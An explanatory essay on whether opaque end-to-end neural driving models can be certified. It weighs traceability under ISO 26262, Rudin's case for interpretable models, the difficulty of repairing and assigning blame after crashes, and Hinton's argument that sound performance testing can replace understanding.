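# Opaque machine-learning driving models and whether they can be certified

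## What is an opaque driving model, and what would it mean to certify one?

A driving model is software that uses data from a car's cameras and other sensors to determine how the car should move. For more than two decades, engineers wrote much of that software by hand, as rules. A growing share of it now consists of neural networks, which are large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training program adjusts over many examples until the output is close to the desired one. Nobody writes the rule that a trained network follows, and nobody can work out a large network's rule by reading its weights. Such a model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even when they have all of its code and weights.

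Certification is the finding that a car meets the safety requirements for the road, and it must be made before the car goes on sale or carries passengers. Its procedures were developed for things an inspector can measure, such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether those procedures can be extended to a neural network that no inspector can interpret.

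### One camera frame, two designs

Suppose a camera behind the windscreen takes a picture in which a woman is stepping off the kerb beside a parked van.

In a modular system, separately built parts run in sequence and pass each other outputs in a fixed format. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the usual order. A localisation part works out where the car is on its map. A perception part finds the objects in the scene and estimates their positions and speeds. Its output might be "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, walking left at 1.3 metres per second". A prediction part forecasts the pedestrian's path over the next several seconds, a planning part picks a path and speed for the car, and a control part converts these into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. If the car fails to slow down, an engineer can use the log to find which part was at fault. For example,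 the perception part may have missed the pedestrian, or the prediction part may have wrongly forecast that she would stop at the kerb.

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and braking commands. A camera picture enters as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies and adds these to produce new grids of numbers, each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the path or the commands. An engineer with full access can print every number in every layer, but cannot point to the one that represents a pedestrian in the picture, or even be sure there is one, because the information about the pedestrian may be spread across thousands of values that also represent a van or the light on the road. If the car fails to slow down,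 the log contains the picture, an output with no brake command, and the calculations between them. The computer carried out those calculations correctly, so the log shows no arithmetic error that would explain the failure.

Newer end-to-end designs can be partly inspected. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that compresses images from several cameras into a small set of learned tokens, which are lists of numbers. One part of the network generates candidate paths from the tokens, and another part scores them, with separate sub-scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. An engineer can draw the paths on a map and see which sub-scores made one outscore another. But the tokens are unreadable, and the sub-scores come from a network that learned to copy a reference scorer. If the network gave a high safety score to a path that runs through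 the woman, an engineer could read the score but nobody could explain where it came from.

### Nvidia's steering network of 2016

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University showed that a tiny network called ALVINN could be trained to steer a car on public roads. Most later work starts from the example of a network built at the chip maker Nvidia. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes that network in detail.

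They mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video along with the driver's steering angle. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving, most of it from central New Jersey. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane and sampled those at ten frames a second. They then added shifted and rotated copies of the images, each paired with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. They needed these because a network trained only on good driving has no examples of recovering from a mistake, so the car slowly drifts off the road.

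The network had nine layers, about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections. Its single output was a steering command, with none for brakes or throttle. The command was expressed as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, and was zero for driving straight, negative for left turns and positive for right turns. Training adjusted the weights to minimise the average squared difference between this output and the recorded or corrected command.

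To grade it in simulation the team counted an intervention each time the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and charged six seconds for each:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed seconds) × 100

On real roads, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The share was about 98% on a typical local drive, and the car also drove ten miles of a divided highway with no takeovers. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, 98% would still mean twelve takeovers an hour.

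Although the network was small, its designers could not say which part did what. They had meant the five middle layers to pick out features of the scene and the last three to act as the controller, but they note that training everything together leaves no clean break between the two. Still, when they gave the network a picture of an unpaved road, the activity in the first two feature layers showed the road's outline, which nobody had ever labelled for it. The activity looked mostly like noise when the picture was of a forest.

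Bojarski and colleagues argue that engineers choose intermediate steps such as lane detection partly because people find them easy to interpret, and that nothing guarantees these steps give the best driving. They therefore left these steps out of their network in the hope of better performance. They end the paper by calling for ways to verify the network's robustness and to show more of its inner processing.

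### What cars run on in 2026

Ten years later this approach drives cars that people can buy. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network running from the cameras to the controls. Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), described the present version in a June keynote, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. A single network takes in camera video, maps, navigation, audio and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering command and the next acceleration. He gave an illustrative figure of about two billion input tokens for thirty seconds of driving, but said this was not the exact configuration.

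He gave up separate parts because, in his view, too much of driving consists of small value judgements that nobody can write down. For example, a car that meets a giant puddle has to choose between driving through it and swinging into the oncoming lane, which is normally forbidden but appears to be empty. He also thinks that fixed interfaces throw away information that later steps could have used. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) similarly says that modular designs are easier to interpret, but that an error in one part passes to the next.

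Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, presents itself as taking a different approach. Its vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has the longest head start, and a high safety standard burdens its rivals more.

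The technical gap is narrower than the publicity suggests. Waymo originally ran many specialised models, such as ones for pedestrians and traffic lights, but later merged them into a few large ones, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the resulting system. One network fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for quick reactions. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a third that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Engineers train the whole chain together, with error signals passed back from the end to the beginning, so it counts as an end-to-end driving model. But the chain also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of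 the road in readable form, and a separate layer checks each proposed path.

In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explains that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so a system with separate modules can still be trained end-to-end. Wayve presents its network as seamless, but the article points to a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram of it. The article also offers a reasonable guess that Wayve and Tesla play down their modules because investors like the simpler story.

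### Opacity comes in degrees

Modular driving systems are also partly opaque, so they can't be cleanly separated from black boxes. They have relied on neural networks for perception for years. An engineer can see the bounding box that such a network draws around a pedestrian, but not why it drew the box or why it drew none around the next pedestrian. In a modular system, this opacity is confined to a component whose output people can check against the camera image.

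Several other designs fall between that arrangement and the Nvidia network. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes a 2015 approach in which a network first estimates a few measures that people chose in advance, such as the distance to surrounding cars, instead of going directly from pixels to actions. Waymo's chain passes on readable objects together with learned lists of numbers that have no labels. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's network can also predict vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, and engineers use these predictions for debugging. The term "black box" can therefore refer to different parts of a driving system's route from camera to brake.

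### Three reasons a model may be closed to inspection

People also use the word "opaque" for different problems. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scores, distinguishes secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training among observers, and opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. Certifiers can hire people with the training, so for cars the first and third problems remain. The third is easier to think about as two problems, the model's size and its lack of human concepts.

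Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. If a company keeps its model's weights and training data to itself, outsiders cannot inspect them, but a law could require the company to disclose them to an authority in confidence. Secrecy matters to journalists, rival firms and crash victims. The debate over opaque models is about a different problem, which is that even the makers, who have all the files, have difficulty understanding how the models work.

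Size is a harder problem, because a system may have too many steps for one person to go through. Organisations still know how to manage size alone. One person couldn't check a payroll program with a million rules, but a team can divide it up and check each rule against its purpose.

That remedy fails when the parts match no human concept. The 250,000 parameters in Nvidia's network would fill a 500-page book at 500 numbers per page. A team could divide up the book and learn nothing about how the network handles pedestrians, because no page is about pedestrians. This is because the network's internal quantities come from training. In early self-driving software, a programmer decided what to record about a nearby vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no such list of variables is enough for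 good driving, and Waymo's networks now learn what to record. The resulting record is presumably better, but its values are no longer labelled.

The dispute over certification concerns size and missing concepts. Full disclosure would leave both where they are.

### Following the workings, or receiving an explanation

Interpretability, the opposite of opacity, also has several meanings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the term as if everyone agreed on what it meant. He split it into two broad categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is an understanding of how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's output that someone produces after training, and it may not reveal how the model works.

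He distinguishes three levels of transparency. At the strictest, a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about ten months to get through the Nvidia network's 27 million connections for a single frame, and the car's computer handled thirty frames a second. A looser standard requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning expressible in plain words. Hand-written code comes close, since somebody had a purpose for each line, and the messages between the parts of a modular system meet this standard too. The last level concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a simple linear model will settle on a single solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the procedures for deep networks will work on a new problem.

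Lipton thinks that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree, though an older method, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The code that Tesla deleted was also too large for anyone to hold in their head, but an engineer could take out its parts and examine them one at a time.

A post-hoc explanation may be a heat map marking the pixels where a change would most affect the output, a sentence in ordinary language giving a reason, or a set of past cases that resemble the present one. All of these leave the model as it is, so they don't reduce its performance, and they can be useful. They can also look right and be wrong. Lipton describes a game-playing program that researchers paired with a second model, which they trained to produce the explanations human players had given. The sentences were plausible, but nothing tied them to how the program had chosen its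 move. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites several papers that question whether heat maps and similar methods for ranking the important inputs match what the model did.

A car's screen could show "slowing for pedestrian" even if the network had braked because of a van's tail lights. If the van were parked with its lights off, the car might not brake for the pedestrian. Tesla's additional outputs raise a similar doubt. Elluswamy likens them to reasoning traces and says that engineers can trace a wrong action back to the point where the reasoning failed. That works to the extent that the steering command depends on the same internal values as the displayed box around the pedestrian. A network could draw the box correctly but steer using other information, and engineers would have to examine its internals or run a well-designed experiment to find out.

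### Type approval, self-certification and the safety case

Under type approval, the system used in the European Union, an authority certifies a vehicle before it goes on sale. The maker presents a representative vehicle and its documents to the approval authority of one member state, and a technical body runs the tests required by regulation. If the vehicle passes, the approval covers every car the maker builds to the same design, and other member states generally accept it. For a driving model, the design includes the software, so a large update can mean that the approval has to be reconsidered. Because approval comes before sale, an official has to decide whether to certify an opaque model before any customer uses it.

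Under self-certification, the system used in the United States, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the rules, and no official approves the car first. The federal road safety agency can later buy and test cars, investigate suspected defects, and force a recall. The maker's declaration covers only what the written standards require. If no standard sets a requirement for how driving software picks a path, the maker has nothing to declare on that point, and investigators check it only after something has gone wrong.

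A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It fits under either legal system, since an authority can require one before it approves a vehicle, or a company can write one to decide whether to launch. The main claim might be "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver on these streets in daylight". It is supported by narrower claims, such as that the car yields to pedestrians, and each of these needs support from tests, analysis or design. Reviewers then look for weaknesses in the argument. With a modular system, the claim about pedestrians can rest partly on the design, because one part detects people and another has instructions to yield to them. An end-to-end driving model provides much less evidence of this kind, so its safety case must rely on the record of what the car did when it met pedestrians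 in tests.

How strong the evidence must be depends on whether a person is supervising the car. In driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. Tesla says on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page that the features neither make the car fully autonomous nor replace the driver, even though the car can drive almost anywhere with them. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this class of product "L2++", after Level 2 on the engineers' scale of automation, which requires human supervision. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, within stated limits, without human supervision. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 on the same scale. Tesla offers both kinds of system. Elluswamy reported 1.3 million vehicles with its self-driving software and a robotaxi service with nobody at the wheel in three Texas cities.

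Certifiers have to assess similar networks differently depending on whether a human driver supervises them. For driver assistance, the certifier has to judge the car and the driver together, including whether a driver who has watched the car drive well for weeks will still catch its mistake in time. An automated driving system has no driver to catch mistakes, so either the network's errors must be rare enough or other equipment in the car must stop them.

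People disagree about whether an opaque model can be certified. Some argue that a model whose reasons nobody can check should not drive on public roads, however well it has done in tests. Others argue that if a test is good enough to trust, nobody needs to understand the model.

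## Why do some researchers say such models should not drive cars?

Researchers have three main arguments against opaque driving models. The arguments support different conclusions, though all three can sound like calls for a ban. Only some of their premises are convincing when applied to cars.

### Tracing a requirement to a part of the design

Carmakers develop safety-critical software under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for preventing harm caused by malfunctions, known as functional safety. Engineers list the hazards and set a safety goal for each. They grade the risk from A to D, with D the most serious, and higher grades require more rigorous work. From each goal they derive requirements, then a design made of components, then the code inside each component. They then test in the opposite order, from single components to the whole system. An assessor can trace any requirement to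 the code that implements it and to that code's test.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked what happens to this procedure when engineers train part of the software instead of writing it. They worked from the standard's 2011 edition. Their argument against end-to-end driving models comes to this:

1. An assessor can certify safety-critical software only by tracing each safety requirement to a part of the design that carries it out, and to a test of that part.
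2. An end-to-end driving model has no such parts.
3. Therefore an assessor cannot certify an end-to-end driving model.

Take the requirement "yield to a pedestrian on a crossing". In a modular system, engineers might divide it up like this (the figures are invented):

| Part | What it has to do | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Report every person on or beside the crossing from 40 metres away | Show it labelled pictures of crossings |
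| Prediction | Forecast who will be in the car's path within four seconds | Give it recorded tracks of people walking |
| Planning | Choose a speed that stops the car before the line if anyone will be in its path | Type in imaginary pedestrians at many distances and speeds |
| Control | Deliver the braking that the plan calls for | Measure stopping distances on a track |

The perception part is probably a neural network, and Salay and colleagues accept that. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but "identify pedestrians" is still a complete high-level requirement, and an assessor can trace it to the hazard of hitting one. Engineers can specify what the training pictures must cover and add partial rules, such as rejecting any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall.

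In an end-to-end driving model, a requirement such as yielding at crossings applies to the network as a whole, not to a separate part that can be checked. The only way to test it is to send the car towards crossings, on a road or in simulation, and watch whether it yields. The developers also didn't write the requirement into the network; they trained it on recordings of human drivers, most of whom yielded.

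Even if a researcher finds a cluster of internal values that rises whenever someone steps onto a crossing, Salay and colleagues would not count it as a component. The cluster emerged from training, and retraining on slightly different data can change the network's internal structure arbitrarily, so a trace from a requirement to that cluster may no longer hold in the next version. Borg, Englund and Durán (2017), in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, describe the same difficulty for carmakers, who must show that the delivered car satisfies every safety requirement and now have to trace some of those requirements to a deep neural network.

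Many of the checks in the standard also do not apply to such models. Its part on software lists 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to single units of code. Salay and colleagues reviewed those 34, assuming that engineers would use machine learning only inside units, and found that about 40% do not apply to a trained model. One of them, for example, forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, but a network has no variable names. Testing at boundary values still works, because it does not depend on how the unit was made. The other 41 techniques concern the architecture, and an end-to-end model has very little architecture in the standard's sense. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard should not encourage end-to-end use, and in their closing summary they go further and say it should allow machine learning only at the level of components.

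The argument is weakest in its first premise, which treats a procedure designed for hand-written code as the only way to establish confidence. Salay and colleagues themselves found the standard so biased towards languages such as C that it causes problems for other mature styles of programming. They propose restating each technique in terms of its intent, but a maker might then satisfy that intent without providing a trace. Standards bodies have also since written newer documents for machine learning. Salay and colleagues concede that a pedestrian detector violates the standard's assumption that engineers can specify every component completely, yet they would still allow it. Anyone who accepts that detector needs a reason to reject a larger network that can't be completely specified either.

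*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) is among the most thorough attempts to adapt the ISO 26262 safety standard to machine learning. It restates the standard's software requirements one by one for trained components and adds new ones where it finds gaps, but it still treats end-to-end use as a separate case.

Dividing a driving system into separate parts can reduce the number of tests it needs. For example, a car might face 50 kinds of pedestrian appearance, 40 arrangements of traffic and 10 road surfaces. If appearance matters only to perception, traffic only to planning and the surface only to control, 100 tests cover everything. In a single network, any of the 20,000 combinations might matter. The reduction is real only if the parts are that independent, which Elluswamy's complaint about fixed interfaces gives some reason to doubt. Salay and colleagues cite a related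 result by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, that an end-to-end network sometimes needs exponentially more training examples than a programmed architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua lead the supplier Mobileye and have a commercial interest in the question.

Another response is to keep the first premise and put a traceable part next to the network. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, propose an architecture that separates the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions. They saw significant challenges in certifying the driving algorithms themselves, but thought it feasible to design the car around them so that existing software safety methods would apply. The requirement about crossings could then apply to a runtime monitor, a simpler program that can block the network's plan. The monitor needs a detector that an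 assessor can trust to tell whether someone is on the crossing. If it has one, the argument rules out only certifying the network, and an assessor might still certify the car.

Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, add that designers can build in observability points, where testers can check whether a vehicle passes a test for the right reason. An end-to-end network has such a point only if its designers add one, as Tesla has with its extra outputs, and even then the steering may not depend on it.

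### Building a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to opaque models in general. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes her cases mainly from courts, hospitals, lenders and electricity grids. Her argument runs:

1. Where a model's errors can do serious harm, people need to know why it gives its outputs.
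2. Post-hoc explanations are not a reliable way to find out.
3. Developers can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the opaque one.
4. Therefore, in high-stakes uses, they should build the interpretable model.

She first argues for the second premise on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the same as the model, and people wouldn't need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones.

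An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that its model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks this inference was invalid. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of one that uses only age and criminal history.

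Heat maps show where in a picture a network finds its evidence, but not how it uses that evidence. In Cynthia Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". In a driving scene, a bright patch over a pedestrian would fit both a network that is about to brake and one that expects the pedestrian to wait.

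Rudin supports the third premise with several comparisons. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS found three rules with similar error rates. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for a black box plus an explanation, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes.

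She also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that come close to the best accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read, though she makes clear that this is a conjecture.

### From tables to camera pictures

All of those comparisons use tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of prior offences. A camera frame has a very large number of brightness values, and a short list of rules about single pixels would be useless. Rudin acknowledges that sparse rules make no sense for pixels and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), a paper from her own group, also states that deep networks far outperform traditional interpretable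 models on images.

So for cameras her third premise depends on deep networks with a readable last stage. Her group introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. An added layer holds ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is the list of numbers for a patch from a real training photograph, for example the head of a red-bellied woodpecker. The layer measures the distance d between each prototype and every patch in the new photograph, and turns it into a score:

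similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is high for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The layer keeps the best score for each prototype, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. For one woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392. Because the network uses these scores to choose the species, they can't be inconsistent with its decision, as a separate explanation can.

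Accuracy held up fairly well. Chen and colleagues built the design on six ordinary networks and tested it on photographs cropped to show a single bird. It was more accurate than the plain version in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. On 196 models of car, the difference was no more than three points. The three networks with reported results on full bird photographs scored four to six points lower than on cropped ones, though an ordinary network would presumably lose some accuracy too. A driving model would have to work without images cropped in advance around each object. A three-point loss matters little when telling sparrows apart, but missing three more pedestrians in every hundred would be unacceptable in a car.

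Later work has applied the method more widely, but still to classifying images. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, adapted it to a newer type of network. They list autonomous vehicles among the uses that need interpretable models, but their model classifies images rather than driving a car. On breast scans, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) found that black-box models performed better than prototype models, though the prototype models were competitive.

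A more damaging objection is that the readable stage depends on an unreadable one. The network measures similarity using numbers it has learned, and nobody knows what makes two images similar by that measure. Baniecki and Biecek showed in *Birds look like cars* (2025) that a prototype network could identify bird species with 85% accuracy while its prototypes were pieces of cars. A person who sees two matching bird heads naturally assumes that the network matched them because they were heads. That assumption may be false, and the neat picture makes people less likely to question it.

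Defenders can answer that Baniecki and Biecek manipulated the network on purpose. Normal training ties each prototype to a patch from a real training picture, and Ma and colleagues insist on that step because without it a prototype is an arbitrary list of numbers. This addresses the manipulation but doesn't settle what "similar" means inside the network.

Prototypes may help people catch errors even if they are imperfect. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a user study with a simulated car that had learned to get round a track as fast as possible. One group saw prototype images, while the other was told only that the car had trained on millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. When the car failed in situations unlike its training, the people who had seen prototypes rated its safety more accurately, while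 the others tended to overestimate it. This supports the premise that people need reasons to catch errors, but it does not show whether an interpretable driving model can match the best opaque one.

Driving also differs from naming birds because the output is a path, and the right path depends on how several people are moving at once and how they react to the car. According to *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), researchers who make driving software interpretable by design often have it choose among named manoeuvres, sometimes by simulating where each would lead. The review warns that these methods rely on extensive expert knowledge and may not scale to more complex decisions.

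Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an end-to-end model to keep its internal activity sparse and confined to small regions of the image. They report fewer infractions and a higher route completion rate than the top entries on the leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator. This is decent evidence that some interpretability can come without a loss of performance. However, the method only shows people which image regions contributed to a command, as the husky's heat map did.

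For driving, the third premise has some support but is unproven, and a lot depends on who has to prove it. Rudin suggested a mandate under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter version, which would allow a black box only if the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. It adds that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be deployed for such decisions.

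The 2018 mandate would let end-to-end cars stay on the road until somebody built an interpretable car that drove as well. The 2021 version would probably keep them off the road for good, because a company can hardly prove that nobody will find a better design. Rudin also makes a milder proposal, that companies be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This looks like the most workable of her ideas for cars, since it would at least put numbers on a trade-off that both sides currently just assert.

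### Repair and blame after a crash

In a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck that the system had failed to spot. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* examined what investigators could learn about systems that rely on machine learning. Karl Iagnemma, an MIT research scientist and the founder of the automated-taxi company nuTonomy, told the magazine that an end-to-end system would be hard to interrogate because developers train it on examples of safe driving and get "a fairly inscrutable function". The reporter added that failures can be difficult to explain.

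Iagnemma did not discuss retraining or legal blame. Combined with what Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki say about retraining, though, his remark leads to an argument that goes further than he did:

1. After a serious crash, the maker must be able to identify the fault and show that the repair removed it without adding another.
2. Nobody can identify the fault inside an end-to-end driving model.
3. Makers repair such a model by retraining it, which can change its behaviour in any situation.
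4. Therefore the maker cannot do what the first premise requires, and the model should not be on the road.

If the car hits the woman stepping off the kerb beside the parked van, an engineer might be able to use a modular system's log to trace the error to the prediction part. If that part's code is hand-written, the engineer finds and changes the faulty condition, and a reviewer can read the change and confirm that the rest of the code is unchanged.

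To fix an end-to-end model, engineers might collect 5,000 clips of people stepping out from beside vans and retrain it. Retraining can change any weight in the network. The new version stops for the woman, but it may also brake for a picture of a person painted on a van, or react more slowly to cyclists, though no cyclist was involved in the crash. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, and that two such networks can behave alike but have very different structures. This makes it difficult to debug a model or reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

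Interpretable networks have a milder version of this problem. Donnelly and colleagues say that users of a ProtoPNet can easily spot a bad prototype, but that retraining to remove it is slow and "not guaranteed to resolve the issue". They instead freeze the base network and the prototypes, then calculate the Rashomon set, which is the whole family of final-layer weights that give close to the best result on the training data. When a user rejects a prototype, the program either finds weights in this set that don't use it or reports that none exist.

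Calculating the family of models took under 20 minutes for all 18 combinations of network and data set, and accuracy on test pictures did not drop as the researchers removed up to 100 prototypes at random. In one case, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight on prototype 415, which was fairly different. So a repair also makes changes the engineer did not ask for, but the engineer can see what they are. The pictures were of birds, cars and dogs, and the guarantee covers performance only on the training data.

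Blame is also harder to assign. When different firms supply the detector and the planner, a log may show whose part failed. With a single network, the fault could lie in the recordings, the selection of clips, the training settings or the tests before release, and investigators can't tell which from the crash log.

However, a maker can find the cause of an error without reading the network's weights. It can run the network on the sensor recording again with the van edited out, or with the woman half a metre further left, and see which change makes the car brake. MIT Technology Review itself says that finding the feature behind an error is hard "though not impossible". After retraining, the maker can run all those variations again, along with every older test. Teams that write code by hand do the same, because a small edit to code can also break a distant part of the program. If one company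 trained the network and sold the car, a court could also hold it liable for running someone over without establishing which weight caused the error.

This is a good objection, and it shows that the second premise is too strong as stated. But engineers cannot easily learn the extent of a fault from replay. A replay may show that the car would have braked if the van had been absent, but the underlying weakness could involve white vans, people whose legs are hidden, or anyone close to a large flat surface. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can read the condition and know when it applies. With an opaque model, engineers can learn the extent of the fault only by running more replays, each of which tests a variation that somebody thought of. Compensating the victim through liability doesn't solve this problem, because an authority still has to decide whether every other car with the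 same software can keep driving.

According to MIT Technology Review, Toyota was already paying for research at MIT on vehicles that explain their actions after the fact. Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations would apply to any such explanation produced by a separate program.

Iagnemma was worried about overreaction. He said that treating a single accident as proof of recklessness would set a very high standard for developers. He ran a company that was developing automated taxis, so he had an interest in a lower standard. His position also makes his remark about inscrutability more credible, because the remark reflected badly on his own industry.

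### Do not build, do not approve, or prefer the readable model

A critic of opaque driving models could be making any of three demands. The first is that developers not put an end-to-end driving model in a car at all. The second is that developers may build one but must keep it off public sale until an assessor has examined more than its test results. The third is that developers choose an interpretable model over an opaque one, but only when the two perform equally well.

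The traceability argument supports requiring inspection before approval. Salay and colleagues were advising on what a certification standard should permit. The arrangement that Koopman and Wagner describe lets the assessor inspect the simpler safety functions around the network.

The argument about repair supports the same demand, and it also implies that one inspection before sale is not enough. If retraining can change a model's behaviour in any situation, an authority that examined one version has only limited knowledge of the next.

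Rudin's argument also supports preferring interpretable models only when they perform as well as opaque ones. Suppose an interpretable car had 12 serious crashes per 100 million miles and an opaque one had 10. Her 2018 mandate would allow the opaque car unless the interpretable one also got down to 10. The 2021 wording is closer to "do not approve", since it requires the maker to prove that no interpretable model performs as well.

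The conclusion that opaque cars should not be built doesn't follow from these arguments alone. A critic would also have to show either that no test or monitor could make an opaque car safe enough, or that a safer kind of car is already available. Crash rates like those in the example would help settle this, but measuring them takes an enormous number of miles.

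## Why do others say a good test can replace understanding?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued in a December 2018 interview with Wired that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform. He thought it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on an explanation of how the systems work. People can't explain most of what they do, he said, and demanding an explanation forces them to make up a story. A network that recognises pedestrians stores what it has learned in about a billion numbers, and he argued that if simple rules could do the job, programmers would have found them long ago. He said that if a self-driving car has far fewer accidents than a human driver, that is a good thing even if nobody quite knows how it does it.

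His view depends on three premises:

1. What matters in deciding whether a car may drive itself is how much harm it does, compared with the driving it would replace.
2. A sound test measures that harm.
3. Once people trust the measurement, an explanation of the model adds nothing to the decision.
4. Therefore an authority with a sound test can approve a car whose driving model nobody understands.

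Someone who accepts this argument can still prefer interpretable models. They only deny that an authority has to insist on one.

In 2020 Hinton posted a hypothetical on Twitter about a cancer patient who must choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Rudin's group answered in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody has to choose between an accurate robot and a less accurate human once someone builds an interpretable robot. That is true, but nobody has shown that an interpretable car can drive as well as the best opaque one. Until somebody does, the choice remains, and on Hinton's figures banning the AI surgeon would mean ten fewer cures per hundred patients.

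Hinton has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him, around the time he left Google, as saying that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, and Digital Journal (2026) reported his call for strict regulation. Those warnings are about very capable general systems, and asking for control is different from asking for an explanation, since people control horses without knowing how horses think. His view on cars seems not to have changed. In a later conversation, summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he cited self-driving cars as a technology the public might resist even if it caused fewer accidents than human drivers.

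### Whose harm counts

Two cars with the same injury rate can differ in whom they hurt. Suppose each causes ten serious injuries per 100 million miles. The first car injures much the same people as human drivers do, while most of the second car's victims are wheelchair users, because it brakes late for them. Few authorities would treat the two cars alike. One contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) says that people who care about the qualities of a model come to care more about the kind of mistakes it makes than the number.

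The premise still holds if "harm" includes who suffers it. Testers can count injuries by group, and Hinton himself told Wired that regulators should run experiments to check for bias. This requires a larger test, because testers need enough data on every group that matters.

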